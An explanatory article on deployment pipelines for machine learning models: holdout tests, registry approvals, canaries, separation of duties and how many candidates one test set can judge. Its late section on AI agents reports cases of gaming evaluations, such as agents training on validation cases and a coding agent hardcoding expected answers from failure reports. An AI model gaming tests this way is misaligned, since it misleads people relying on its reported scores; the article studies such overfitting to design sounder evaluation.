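# Staged promotion gates and human sign-off in machine learning deployment pipelines

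## What stands between a trained model and its users?

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applications and spot stolen cards; software companies use them to rank search results and run chatbots. The world that the data describe keeps changing, so these organisations keep training replacements. Many of them test each replacement on stored data, have a named person approve it, try it next to the existing model, and release it to a small share of users before it serves everyone. They also keep a way to return to the previous model if the new one causes problems. Engineers call the whole sequence a deployment pipeline.

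A *candidate* is a model version that someone has proposed for use but that serves nobody yet. The *current model* is the version that serves users now. The industry often calls the current model the "champion" and its rival the "challenger". *Promotion* moves a candidate one step closer to full use. A *gate* is a checkpoint with a rule for deciding whether promotion goes ahead, and *sign-off* is a named person's recorded approval.

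Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, which describes the company's practice in 2025, reports over 20,000 training jobs a month for more than 400 uses. If just one job in a hundred yielded a serious candidate, there would be 200 candidates a month, or about ten every working day. Automated systems could push the number far higher, and some of the checks would scale much better than others.

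### The route of a fraud detector

Suppose a card issuer has retrained its fraud detector on last year's payments. The model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the issuer holds any payment that scores above 0.9. The issuer often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, weeks later.

The holdout test comes first. Engineers run the candidate on payments held out of training, whose outcomes they already know, and count the fraud it catches and the honest customers it would have wrongly flagged. This shows whether what the model learnt carries over to new payments. Recent payments make a better test than old ones. *PDx* (2025), a credit-risk system for digital lenders, likewise uses the newest held-out data to compare the current model with its challengers every month.

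If the results are good enough, the pipeline enters the candidate in a *model registry*, a database that stores model versions with their evidence and approval status. The entry identifies the exact model up for approval and where it came from. Someone with authority, perhaps the head of fraud risk, then reads the evidence and records a yes or a no. This sign-off decides whether the organisation is willing to answer for this model in this use, which no accuracy score can settle. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a survey of how data-heavy products have changed the software development lifecycle, describes pipelines that retrain, test and release models automatically and require human approval only for consequential cases.

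In *shadow deployment*, the candidate scores copies of live payments while the current model still makes every decision. The team learns whether the candidate can handle real inputs at real speed and how often it would have decided differently. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, call it the usual first step of deployment, and by 2025 Uber applied it in over 75% of its critical online uses. But disagreement between two models does not show which is right. Uber's fully automatic shadowing mostly detects shifts in predictions, so someone still has to determine whether a shift is an improvement.

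A *canary release* lets the candidate make real decisions for a small share of payments, so that harm can be found before it reaches everybody. However, that share may contain few or none of the rare, severe cases. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a design for overseeing business AI systems, gives ten percent of traffic as an example. The design automatically returns that traffic to the current model if the live results get worse. It uses both offline and online checks because they fail differently. A change can do well on a curated test set but badly on the long tail of real documents.

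An *A/B test* also splits live traffic. The issuer assigns customers at random to the current model or the candidate and compares outcomes such as money lost to fraud, complaints and abandoned purchases. A canary can end within minutes if payments start to fail, but an A/B test has to run long enough to show that the candidate is better.

At full release, the candidate handles every payment and becomes the current model. *Monitoring* then checks whether the reasons for approving it still hold. Because fraud is confirmed late, the team watches missing inputs, the spread of scores and the share of payments held instead. Pekár and colleagues also suggest having people label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, perhaps a few dozen a day. If these checks show a problem, *rollback* returns traffic to an earlier version, which limits how long the mistake lasts. Alenezi notes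 that restoring the old weights (the numbers that training produced) may not be enough, because the earlier version may also need its old input definitions and data transformations.

### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

Each gate accepts or rejects a candidate on limited evidence, so it can pass a bad one or block a good one. Alenezi defines a validation gate as a procedure that accepts or rejects a system based on a finite sample, and considers it statistically sound if the chance of accepting an unacceptable system stays below a declared level. This criterion limits only the first error, so a gate that rejected everything would satisfy it. Factory inspection has long had names for both errors. The engineering statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, calls the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk.

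A small example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose the holdout set contains 20 known frauds, a good candidate catches 90% of fraud in the long run, and a bad one catches 70%. The team promotes any candidate that catches at least a set number of the 20.

| Catches needed to pass | Good candidates blocked | Bad candidates passed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 4% | 24% |
| 17 of 20 | 13% | 11% |
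| 18 of 20 | 32% | 4% |

More evidence reduces both errors at once, which changing the bar cannot do. With 100 known frauds and a bar of 81, both errors fall to about 1% or less. Adding gates has much the same effect as raising the bar. If four gates in a row each independently block 10% of good candidates, about a third of the good candidates never reach users.

The quality of released models also depends on the mix of candidates. If only 10 of 100 candidates are good and the bar is set at 17, about 9 good ones and 10 bad ones pass. The gate stops nearly nine in ten of the bad candidates, yet more than half of those that pass are bad. A pipeline that starts producing many more weak candidates will therefore release worse models on average, even if the gate stays the same.

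Blocking good candidates can do more harm than good. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) used simulations on 13 data streams to compare two policies that retrain whenever a detector flags a change in the data. One deploys the new model immediately, while the other sends it through a two-stage canary first. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining and rollback. When the retraining penalty equaled one wrong prediction, the canary lowered the score on 11 streams and raised it on one. On one stream it rejected 57 new models per run, many of which would have been worth deploying. Removing the canary from a more elaborate system also improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, though the researchers note that a higher retraining penalty can reverse the effect.

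This is good evidence that a strict gate has drawbacks, but weak evidence that a card issuer should drop its canary. The score counts every wrong prediction equally, so a canary that prevents a disaster scores no higher than one that prevents the same number of minor errors. The 13 streams also come from only six base datasets. The simulation closely resembles a recommender that retrains hourly and whose mistakes do little harm, but not a fraud detector that could freeze every card in a country.

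### Where ordinary software tests fall short

To test a tax calculator, a programmer enters an income and compares the result with the correct tax. If the test passes today, it will pass tomorrow on the same code. Testing a machine learning model differs from this in several ways.

Any fraud detector will be wrong about some payments, so a test can only estimate how often it is right. A candidate that catches 18 of 20 frauds may just have been luckier than one that catches 17. The data also change as fraudsters adopt new methods, so a model that passed in March can fail in June even if nobody has changed the code. Alenezi accordingly treats quality as a condition to maintain continuously as the system and its requirements change, rather than a milestone that a team reaches once.

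The team also needs to know exactly what it tested. Alenezi lists code, data, feature definitions, weights, prompts and the runtime environment as jointly determining behaviour. *Features* are the inputs computed for a model, such as the number of payments in the past hour. If the training code and the live system count these payments differently, the candidate receives inputs in service that it never received in testing. Lowering the threshold for a hold from 0.9 to 0.8 stops more customers' payments without changing the weights. Editing a chatbot's prompt can also change its behaviour while the weights stay the same.

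Even the serving software can change a model's output. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one set of language-model weights in nine configurations on 500 prompts. At reduced numerical precision, switching between two mathematically equivalent ways of computing one operation changed the model's first choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) on 8% of prompts. Running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed it on 1%. Such differences barely affect average benchmark scores, because they occur mostly on prompts where two tokens were almost tied. The equivalent in fraud detection would be payments that score very close to 0.9. Engineers who compare only average accuracy before and after a change of serving software could easily miss these changes.

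### Why engineers came to rely on stages

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of practitioners' own reasons. It draws on interviews from 2021 and 2022 with 18 engineers who looked after live models in fields such as finance, advertising and autonomous vehicles. The researchers had expected evaluation and deployment to be largely automatic. Retraining was often automatic, but the engineers personally read the test results and supervised each promotion, usually through one to four stages whose names differed between companies.

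The teams wanted to try models on a few real users at a time, mainly because offline tests had often proved unreliable. Labels for live predictions arrived late, by two weeks or more according to one engineer, so a team might learn of a fault long after it began. Many teams also kept adding examples of recent failures to their validation sets, which helps catch repeated failures but makes scores hard to compare from month to month.

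*Operationalizing Machine Learning* by Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), an earlier paper on the same interviews, describes the individual stages in more detail. One team launched a customer-service chatbot by raising its share of traffic very slowly, adding filters whenever a product manager noticed an odd reply. The engineer who described that launch also used shadow deployment to persuade colleagues that a change was worth making, and another engineer used it to rule out ideas that would eventually fail. Shadowing could not help much with recommender systems, because users cannot click on a recommendation they never see. (Fraud detection has a similar problem, because once the current model has blocked a payment, the issuer may never learn whether it was legitimate.) An engineer at an autonomous-vehicle company accepted slower releases in return for a common evaluation standard: "We'd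 much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad."

The interviews explain why engineers trusted staged release, but they do not measure how many bad models the stages stopped or how many good ones they delayed. The researchers also recruited interviewees partly through their own professional networks. Alenezi finds the same lack of measurement in the wider literature, which has many interviews and single-company reports but few comparable experiments.

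### What the gates use up

Gates consume four things that are hard to get more of: fresh labels, live traffic, calendar time and expert attention.

In simulations by Sadeghian and colleagues, a canary stage tested each new model on 900 labelled cases. The test took about 3,700 records because the first of its two stages sent the model only a fifth of the traffic and labels arrived 800 records late at each stage. The whole cycle, from a change in the data to a promoted replacement, took about 6,390 records. On a stream of electricity data, the detector flagged a new change roughly every 1,678 records, so the data could change nearly four times before one candidate was promoted.

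Live traffic is also limited. Around 2018, Uber engineers calculated that ruling out a 3% drop in a typical metric with 90% confidence took about 18,000 users across the old and new versions. Testing a hundred candidates separately would take 1.8 million users. In the interviews by Shankar and colleagues, a manager at a large advertising business said a full staged deployment could take several months, which made it urgent to drop weak ideas early.

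Expert attention was already scarce when people chose most of the experiments by hand. At one small company, three people met weekly to review failed predictions. Ten of the 18 engineers described a central queue of faults in live models. The queue often held more than they could handle in time, so they ranked the faults by priority.

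## How does a model registry record and enforce an approval?

The model registry passes an expert's decision about a candidate model to the software that deploys models. In the simplest design, an approval is one field in a database. A person changes its value, and another program reads the change and starts the deployment. How much control this gives depends on who can change the field and whether a model can reach users without approval.

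### One approval in Amazon SageMaker

Suppose the card issuer uses SageMaker, the machine learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and has just retrained its fraud detector. The training pipeline registers the result as version 8. The sample record in AWS's *Events that Amazon SageMaker AI sends to Amazon EventBridge* includes the storage address of the weights, the software package that runs them, a link to the test results and the pipeline run that produced the version. The pipeline run is part of the model's *lineage*, the record of the code and data used to produce it.

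The team registers the version with the status "PendingManualApproval". The head of fraud risk reads the test results and picks "Approved" or "Rejected" from a menu. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* lists what happens next for teams that use Amazon's project templates.

| Change of status | Automatic result |
|---|---|
| Pending to Approved | Deployment of this version |
| Pending to Rejected | None |
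| Rejected to Approved | Deployment of this version |
| Approved to Rejected | Deployment of the latest version that has Approved status |

The last row makes rejection a form of rollback. If the issuer rejects version 8 after release, the template redeploys version 7, whose approval is still in force even though it may be months old.

The registry does not deploy the model itself. SageMaker sends an event describing the change to EventBridge, an Amazon service that starts one program in response to another. According to AWS, approval leads to deployment only if the team has set up a rule there. SageMaker may send several events for one change, so the deployment program must handle duplicates. The sample event also has two approval fields with opposite values. It marks the model as a whole "Rejected" but its development stage "Approved", so a rule that read the wrong field would deploy a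 rejected model.

The event records the time and the field that changed, but not who changed it. The issuer would have to look that up in CloudTrail, AWS's separate log of account activity, which may not identify the approver if several people share an account.

A script can approve a model even when its status is "PendingManualApproval". AWS explains how to write code that sets the status according to a test score. The registry records the same status, "Approved", whether a person or a script set it.

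### When moving a name deploys a model

MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking and registering models, used to place each model version in one of four fixed stages: none, staging, production or archived. MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* explains that the project deprecated these stages (marked them for removal) as of version 2.9.0, after users complained that the stages were too inflexible. Teams also could not set access controls on a stage.

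Teams now record a version's status with *tags*, labels such as "validation_status: approved". They mark the version in use with an *alias*, a name such as "champion" that points to one version at a time. To control access, they can create separate registered models for development, staging and production, each with its own permissions.

With an alias, the issuer's live system can request "champion" instead of version 7. Once someone points the alias at version 8, the system gets version 8 the next time it loads the model, with no change to its code. This makes release and rollback very easy, but anyone who can move the alias can deploy a model. The approval tag is separate from the alias, and MLflow's documentation describes no built-in rule against pointing "champion" at a version whose tag still reads "pending".

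Databricks, a commercial data platform, has a registry that works with MLflow. According to Databricks' *Model Alias*, a request to move an alias contains the new version number but no evidence, reason or approval. Only the model's owner or an administrator can make the request.

According to Databricks' *Migrate workflows and models to Unity Catalog*, the company's older registry required human approval when someone asked to move a version to another stage. The newer one leaves approval to an optional *deployment job*, a series of tasks that starts whenever someone registers a version. Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* gives an example with evaluation, approval and deployment tasks. The first run always fails at the approval task because nobody has approved the version yet. When an approver clicks a button, Databricks adds a tag with the value "Approved" and resumes the job.

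Databricks' sample code for this step, *approval*, finds the tag and lets the job continue if its value is "approved". It does not check who set the tag or how the model scored. The approval task also controls only the rest of its own job, so the model's owner could still move the "champion" alias directly, and any system that loads the champion would then run an unapproved version. The issuer could mostly prevent this by making an automated account the owner of the production model and letting only the deployment job use that account, though administrators could still get around it.

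### Separating the author from the approver

*Separation of duties* means that no one can approve a change they proposed. The approver may notice a mistake, and someone who wants to make a dishonest change needs the approver's cooperation.

SageMaker's registry does not require a separate approver by default. AWS's *Register a model version in the SageMaker AI model registry* describes "the data scientist or MLOps team" (the staff who run models in production) as able to approve a version. The person who trained the fraud detector could therefore approve it, unless the issuer restricts who can change the status. DataRobot, another commercial platform, prevents anyone from creating and approving a deployment from the same account, according to its *Model deployment approval workflow*. Someone with two accounts could still do both.

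Databricks offers *governed tags*, which only certain people can set. An organisation can use them to stop a model's owner from approving it, or to require one approval from the legal team and another from the security team.

Databricks deployment jobs can also undermine this separation, because they start automatically with the model owner's credentials. Databricks warns that anyone allowed to register a new version can therefore run arbitrary code as part of the job. If those credentials include the right to set the approval tag, code submitted with a version could approve that version. Databricks recommends running the job from an automated account with as few permissions as possible.

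### Which model did the reviewer approve?

An approval of version 8 means little if someone can change version 8 afterwards. Engineers guard against this with a *digest*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different digest.

In AWS's sample event, the software package has a digest, but the weights have only a storage address. If someone replaced the file at that address, the model would change but its entry would look the same. AWS's technical reference shows that the request that sets the approval status can also include a storage address for weights, so a person whose job is only to approve models may also have permission to alter them. The issuer can guard against both problems by storing a digest of the weights with the approval and refusing to deploy any file that does not match. It should do the same for settings such as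 the 0.9 threshold.

The evidence can also stop matching the approval. A DataRobot user can edit a proposed change while it awaits review, so DataRobot numbers the versions of each request and links every review to the version the reviewer saw.

Some organisations approve the training code instead of the finished model, which Databricks recommends in most situations. Engineers review and test the code, then run it in the production environment to train the model. Microsoft's *AI Model Promotion with dstoolkit-mlops-v2* (2025) describes a similar arrangement that Microsoft engineers chose for a customer. They promote the source code, a fixed version of the training data and a set of tests together. An automated pipeline then trains the candidate model on the full dataset and registers it.

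Promoting code puts all of it through the same review and tests and ensures that the live model comes from reviewed code. However, the reviewer approves the training code and may never see the model it produces. If the issuer retrains every night, one approved code change produces about 30 sets of weights in a month. In the workflow Databricks describes, automated checks determine which of these become challengers, and an automated comparison determines whether a challenger replaces the champion. A person approves individual versions only if the team adds that step.

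### Closing the other routes to production

MLflow's governance article *Shared Model Registry* argues that "a bypassable gate is not really a gate". It advises giving pipelines their own accounts and letting most engineers register models but not promote them. Databricks notes that data scientists typically cannot write to the production environment, but recommends letting them read the results there. Unlike a status field, these permissions stop people from putting a model into service directly. Most organisations still keep some emergency access, which needs its own controls.

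An approval status can label a deployment without blocking its use. A new DataRobot deployment that needs review is labeled "NEEDS APPROVAL", but it can already make predictions. DataRobot only recommends contacting an administrator before using it. Once someone approves the deployment, DataRobot adds the word "APPROVED" to the technical data that accompanies each prediction. If the issuer wanted its payment system to ignore predictions without that word, it would have to build the check itself.

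Automated audits can also miss unapproved models in service. Prowler, a security scanner for cloud accounts, has a check that passes if SageMaker's registry contains at least one approved model. A company with one approved model and 20 unapproved models in service would pass. To find the 20, an auditor would have to list every live model and check whether that exact version was approved.

### Rules that a machine can check

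Organisations can write some of their approval rules in a form that software enforces. In Domino Data Lab's *Approvals*, administrators define each approval in a structured text file that names the people who may approve and can list evidence required first. MLflow's article recommends rejecting any registration that lacks an owner, a risk level or a reference to the training data. It also recommends promoting low-risk models automatically once they pass their tests, but requiring a named approver for high-risk models however good their scores are.

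Software can reliably check that a fairness report exists, that it has a recent date and that the approver belongs to the right group. It is much harder to write a rule to check whether the report tested the right customer groups.

DataRobot bases its approval rules on each model's importance. Whoever deploys a model labels it critical, high, moderate or low, based on factors such as the number of predictions and the money at stake. Administrators then decide which events, such as new deployments, model replacements and the deletion of monitoring data, need review at each level, as DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* explains. The issuer could require review every time someone replaces a critical model while letting teams replace low-importance models without it.

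Limiting review to models labeled "critical" saves reviewers' time, but the person who wants to deploy chooses the label. If someone labels a fraud detector "low", no reviewer receives a request. Administrators can reduce this risk by requiring review of all new deployments and of any change to a label. They can also limit a policy to certain groups of users, so that the same action triggers a review for one colleague but not for another.

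ServiceNow's *Explore intelligent approvals* describes a more flexible system for business requests in general. AI reads the organisation's policy document, then approves the request, rejects it or, if the case is unclear, refers it to a person. Nobody has to translate the policy into code, and staff can change the rules by editing the document. But a written policy leaves room for interpretation, so its effect is harder to test in advance than a coded rule's.

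### What happens when a review times out

Administrators can add an automatic action to a DataRobot policy, either "cancel" or "approve", according to DataRobot's *Approval workflows*. The action takes effect if nobody has resolved or cancelled the request within a period the administrator sets. If the policy has no automatic action, the request remains open. DataRobot gives the example of cancelling a model replacement that nobody has reviewed within seven days. Administrators can also have reminders sent to reviewers every 12 hours, 24 hours, 3 days or 7 days.

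The choice of timeout action matters most when reviewers fall behind. Suppose 15 requests arrive every day, reviewers handle ten in order of arrival, and requests time out after seven days. The queue grows until requests wait a full week, and from then on about five a day time out. If the action is "approve", a third of all requests pass without review, which lets more bad candidates through. If it is "cancel", a third fail regardless of quality, which blocks more good ones. Setting the pass mark on a test involves the same trade-off. With no automatic action, the queue keeps growing.

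DataRobot warns administrators that deleting an approval policy triggers its automatic action early for every deployment awaiting approval. Deleting a policy set to "approve" would therefore approve everything in its queue. If the policy had no automatic action, someone would have to resolve each waiting deployment by hand.

### What the record proves

If permissions are set correctly and the approval is tied to a model version that can't be changed, an auditor can establish that someone with authority approved that exact version at a particular time. After a failure, the issuer can find out which model was live and who approved it. DataRobot's history, for example, lists each change, who made it and who reviewed it.

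Such records can get lost when a company changes systems. Databricks' newer registry has no equivalent of the older one's activity section, so Databricks advises customers to copy anything they want to keep into the model version's description. A hand-copied description is weaker evidence than the original log, because the person copying the log can leave things out or get them wrong.

Even a complete record does not prove that the approver examined the model. In SageMaker, choosing "Approved" has the same effect however long the approver spent studying the model. DataRobot lets reviewers explain their decisions but does not require them to. Domino's evidence rules can show that someone supplied a test report, but not that the approver read it or that a careful reader would have found a fault in the model.

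Timestamps can rule out a careful review. If a pipeline registered 60 versions at noon and one person had approved them all by one o'clock, that person spent an average of at most one minute on each.

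## How many candidates can one test set judge?

A holdout set can reliably judge only a limited number of candidates, even if an automated test scores the sixtieth of the day as thoroughly as the first. The set is a finite sample, so every score is partly luck, and each extra candidate is another chance for one to pass by luck. The risk grows if engineers use the scores to design new candidates and then test those on the same cases. This practice, called *adaptive reuse*, can produce models that perform better on the test set than on next month's payments.

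### Labels for one candidate

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that calculates how many labelled cases a test needs and warns the team when it has used them too often. The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its long-run value. Count each test case as 1 if the candidate gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. The average over n cases is the measured accuracy, and the chance that it exceeds the true accuracy by ε or more is at most

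e^(−2nε²)

The team chooses ε, the error it can tolerate, and δ, the chance it will accept of a larger error. Setting the expression equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of labels:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) and a reliability of 0.9999 (δ = 0.0001), ln(10,000) is 9.21, and dividing that by 0.0002 gives about 46,000 labels.

The number of labels needed depends far more on the tolerance than on the reliability. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number, while making a large error ten times less likely adds only about 11,500 labels. A team that could accept a five-point error would need about 1,800 labels.

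The formula is cautious because it holds for a candidate of any accuracy. If the issuer knew that accuracy was near 90%, a standard approximation would put the requirement at about 12,400 labels. But a gate usually has to compare two models, and the basic method needs about 198,000 labels to estimate each accuracy to within half a point. Renggli and colleagues report shortcuts that cut the requirement by up to a factor of 100 for some common conditions.

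Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a fraud detector, because a model that never flags anything is right about nearly every payment. To measure the share of fraud caught to within one percentage point, the card issuer would need 46,000 known frauds. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it would have to collect 46 million payments to get that many.

### Hidden and revealed results

Now suppose the team tests H candidates, all designed before anyone sees a score. Any of them might get lucky. The *union bound* says that the chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the team can keep the total at δ by allowing each candidate only δ/H:

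n = ln(H/δ) / (2ε²)

For 32 candidates this gives about 63,000 labels, and for 1,000 about 81,000. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of H, so adding nearly a thousand candidates requires fewer extra labels than testing the first one.

The same formula applies to candidates designed one after another, as long as the developers don't see the results. One mode of ease.ml/ci accepts every model a developer submits and emails the real result to an address the developer can't read.

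If the developer sees each pass or fail, the second candidate can depend on the result of the first. There are then two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and so on, up to 2^H possible histories after H tests. Renggli and colleagues assume that a developer with the same history would always submit the same next model. Every model that could ever appear therefore belongs to a list that was fixed before testing began, and the union bound can cover the whole list:

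n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

Because H is no longer inside a logarithm, each further result revealed adds about 3,500 labels. For 32 candidates, the total is about 157,000 labels. The table applies both formulas to other cases at the same tolerance and reliability.

| Candidates tested | Labels if results stay hidden | Labels if each pass or fail is revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63,000 | 157,000 |
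| 100 | 69,000 | 393,000 |
| 1,000 | 81,000 | 3.5 million |
| 10,000 | 92,000 | 34.7 million |

Renggli and colleagues assume two seconds per label. At that rate, one person could label 81,000 cases in about six working days, but 3.5 million would take about 244 days, roughly a working year. Fraud labels take longer. Revealing exact scores instead of only a pass or fail would raise the numbers in the right-hand column further, because a score carries more information.

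This many labels are needed for a guarantee that holds against any developer, including one trying to exploit the test set. A smaller set may still give accurate scores, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

### The luck of the winner

Picking the highest scorer biases its score upwards, even if nobody adapts the candidates to earlier test results. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 10,000 cases. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be about 91% accurate, although it is no better than the other candidates.

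This *selection luck* grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of ten scores about 0.5 points too high, and the best of 10,000 about 1.2. A fixed threshold is worse, because the number of candidates that pass by luck grows in proportion to the number tested. If the team promoted every candidate that scored above 90.5%, about 48 of the 1,000 would pass. Live experiments produce false winners in the same way.

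The calculation assumes that candidates make their mistakes independently, which is rarely true of models trained on similar data. With independent errors, exactly one of two models that are each 90% accurate would be right on 18% of the cases. If that share is only 4.5%, their errors have a correlation of 0.75, and the winner's gain from luck falls by half, to about 0.5 points. At 1.8%, the gain falls to 0.3 points. The remaining luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins.

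Correlated errors also limit the harm from adaptive reuse. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Mania and colleagues that a test set stays reliable for longer when the candidates mostly agree. An automated search that makes small edits to one model should therefore be less likely to select a candidate that scored well by luck than a search that tries unrelated designs.

### Reporting only improvements

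The gap between 81,000 and 3.5 million labels comes entirely from what the developer learns. Blum and Hardt (2015) found a way to reveal much less while still telling people when they have improved, which they describe in *The Ladder*. They designed it for competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

Their algorithm stores the best error rate so far and a minimum step, say one percentage point. When a submission arrives, it measures the submission's error rate on the test set. If that rate is lower than the stored best by more than the step, the entrant sees the new figure, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new best. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again. Someone who changes a few predictions to find out which labels are right will usually get the same number back and learn very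 little.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analysed an even simpler version, which reports only whether a submission beat the best so far. This needs fewer labels because fewer histories of results are possible. With 1,000 attempts and seven improvements, the first attempt always counts as an improvement, and the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 999. That allows about 1.4 × 10^15 histories, compared with roughly 10^301 when any pattern of passes and fails is possible. Their formula also guards against scores that are too low, which doubles the count inside the logarithm. The result is about 224,000 labels, a sixteenth of the 3.5 million.

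Most of that saving depends on the limit of seven improvements. Allowing 20 improvements in 1,000 attempts would take about 508,000 labels, and allowing 50 would take about a million. The team has to set limits on both improvements and attempts before it starts, and stop when it reaches either one.

The guarantee covers only the candidates that set a new record. Blum and Hardt accepted this restriction because earlier work had shown, under a standard assumption in computer science, that no efficient method can accurately score every model once the number of adaptively chosen models far exceeds the square of the number of test cases. The restriction matters little for a promotion gate, which doesn't need accurate scores for rejected candidates.

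When Blum and Hardt attacked Kaggle's leaderboard and the Ladder, Kaggle's scores soon became unreliable as submissions increased, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition with little overfitting, the two systems' rankings did not differ significantly. Withholding scores doesn't seem to hinder honest searchers much either. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, AI agents that received only yes-or-no answers did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks.

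### What happened when AI agents did the searching

The formulas describe the worst case, and overfitting in practice has usually been milder. Bertran and colleagues cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of serious overfitting, and another in which researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. The models in those studies were developed largely by people, and by 2026 several groups had run similar tests on AI agents that design, train and compare models by themselves.

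Bertran and colleagues gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight tasks, including work with census records, image recognition and language modelling. For up to several hundred rounds, each agent edited its training code, trained a model and received a score on a validation set whose cases it never saw. On all eight tasks, scores on a separate holdout set closely followed the validation scores.

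They propose that this happens because good modelling strategies are short. To test this, they had a second agent summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for details of individual test cases. They then gave the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The fresh agent beat the original result or came within 5% of it at 38 of 41 checkpoints (the moments when a search had reached a new best score).

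Then the researchers tried to cause overfitting by telling agents to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs" and giving them direct access to the validation data. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which rewarded memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because an agent had trained its model on the validation cases. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed on 6 of the other 64. An issuer could use the same check on a suspiciously good candidate, though this would require another training run.

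Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, reached a different diagnosis of overfitting. Their system, developed at Meta, ran research agents on 30 Kaggle competitions. Earlier research agents had improved for a while and then got worse, which researchers had attributed to overfitting. Those agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. When the Meta team let its agents do the same, they ranked on average at the 57th percentile of human entrants after 24 hours and the 56th after 72 hours. When the team fixed the splits, hid the labels and scored the agents' work externally, they ranked at the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

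Choosing the final model on unseen data made only a marginal difference, though it should have helped a lot if the agents had been memorising the data that guided their search. The team concluded that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and bugs that produced perfect scores. This is mostly selection luck, and it came from the scoring as well as the cases. The team adds that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

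Repeated testing led to overfitting in an experiment described in an appendix to *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a desktop computer. The researchers asked a coding agent for a way to pick 32 of 107 tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on all of them. The agent had the results of six models and tried 34 methods. After each attempt, it learned how well the method predicted each model's score from the results of the other five. The prediction error for these six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but for a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

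Much of the disagreement between these findings can be explained by how many independent cases lay behind each score and whether the agent could see them. In the ordinary runs by Bertran and colleagues, most tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation cases, and the agent could see none of them. The coding agent in the desktop benchmark had six models to predict and could see all six. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so finding a subset that fits six models proves very little.

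Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing happen by accident in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They asked two coding agents to write software that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts, and scored the results on 258 recordings. The failure reports included the expected answers. In each of three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its code. Its error score was about a tenth of that of Anthropic's Claude Code, which hardcoded no verse numbers.

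The researchers then added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, removed the answers from the reports and isolated the runs from each other. The memorisation stopped, but because they made all four changes together, they can't say which of them stopped it. Codex's memorised answers had inflated the first scores, but its general method identified and split verses better than Claude Code's on the held-out recordings.

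For the card issuer, the number of frauds in the holdout set matters most. A set with 20 known frauds is closer to the case of the six models than to that of the 5,000 images, even if it includes a million legitimate payments. The reassuring results also come from searches of at most several hundred rounds, so they are weak evidence about a pipeline that tests many thousands of candidates on one set.

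### Making a test set last

The easiest protection is to keep the labels where the system producing candidates can't read them. The issuer can run each candidate in a separate environment, compare its answers with the labels there, and send back a score or a yes-or-no result. This prevents a candidate from containing the answers, but it can still score well by chance.

Using separate data for the search and the final selection deals with the luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave the agents 80% of the labelled data for training, used 10% to guide the search and kept 10% for the final choice. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to the research agents it compares. Each agent sees only validation scores for 100 steps, and the benchmark then tests its best version once on held-out data.

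If the search sends ten finalists to an unused selection set, about 58,000 labels are enough to judge all ten to within a percentage point at 0.9999 reliability. This number is the same whether the search tried a hundred candidates or a million, because the search didn't use the selection set. The search data can be much smaller, since a mistake there wastes a place among the finalists but doesn't give the approver a false score.

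The selection set also becomes less reliable with use, because each promotion reveals something about it to the developers. After 32 revealed results, the requirement is back at 157,000 labels. Renggli and colleagues therefore plan how many tests each test set will be used for. The system counts the tests and emails the team a request for new labels when the count reaches that number. The developers can then use the old set for their own experiments.

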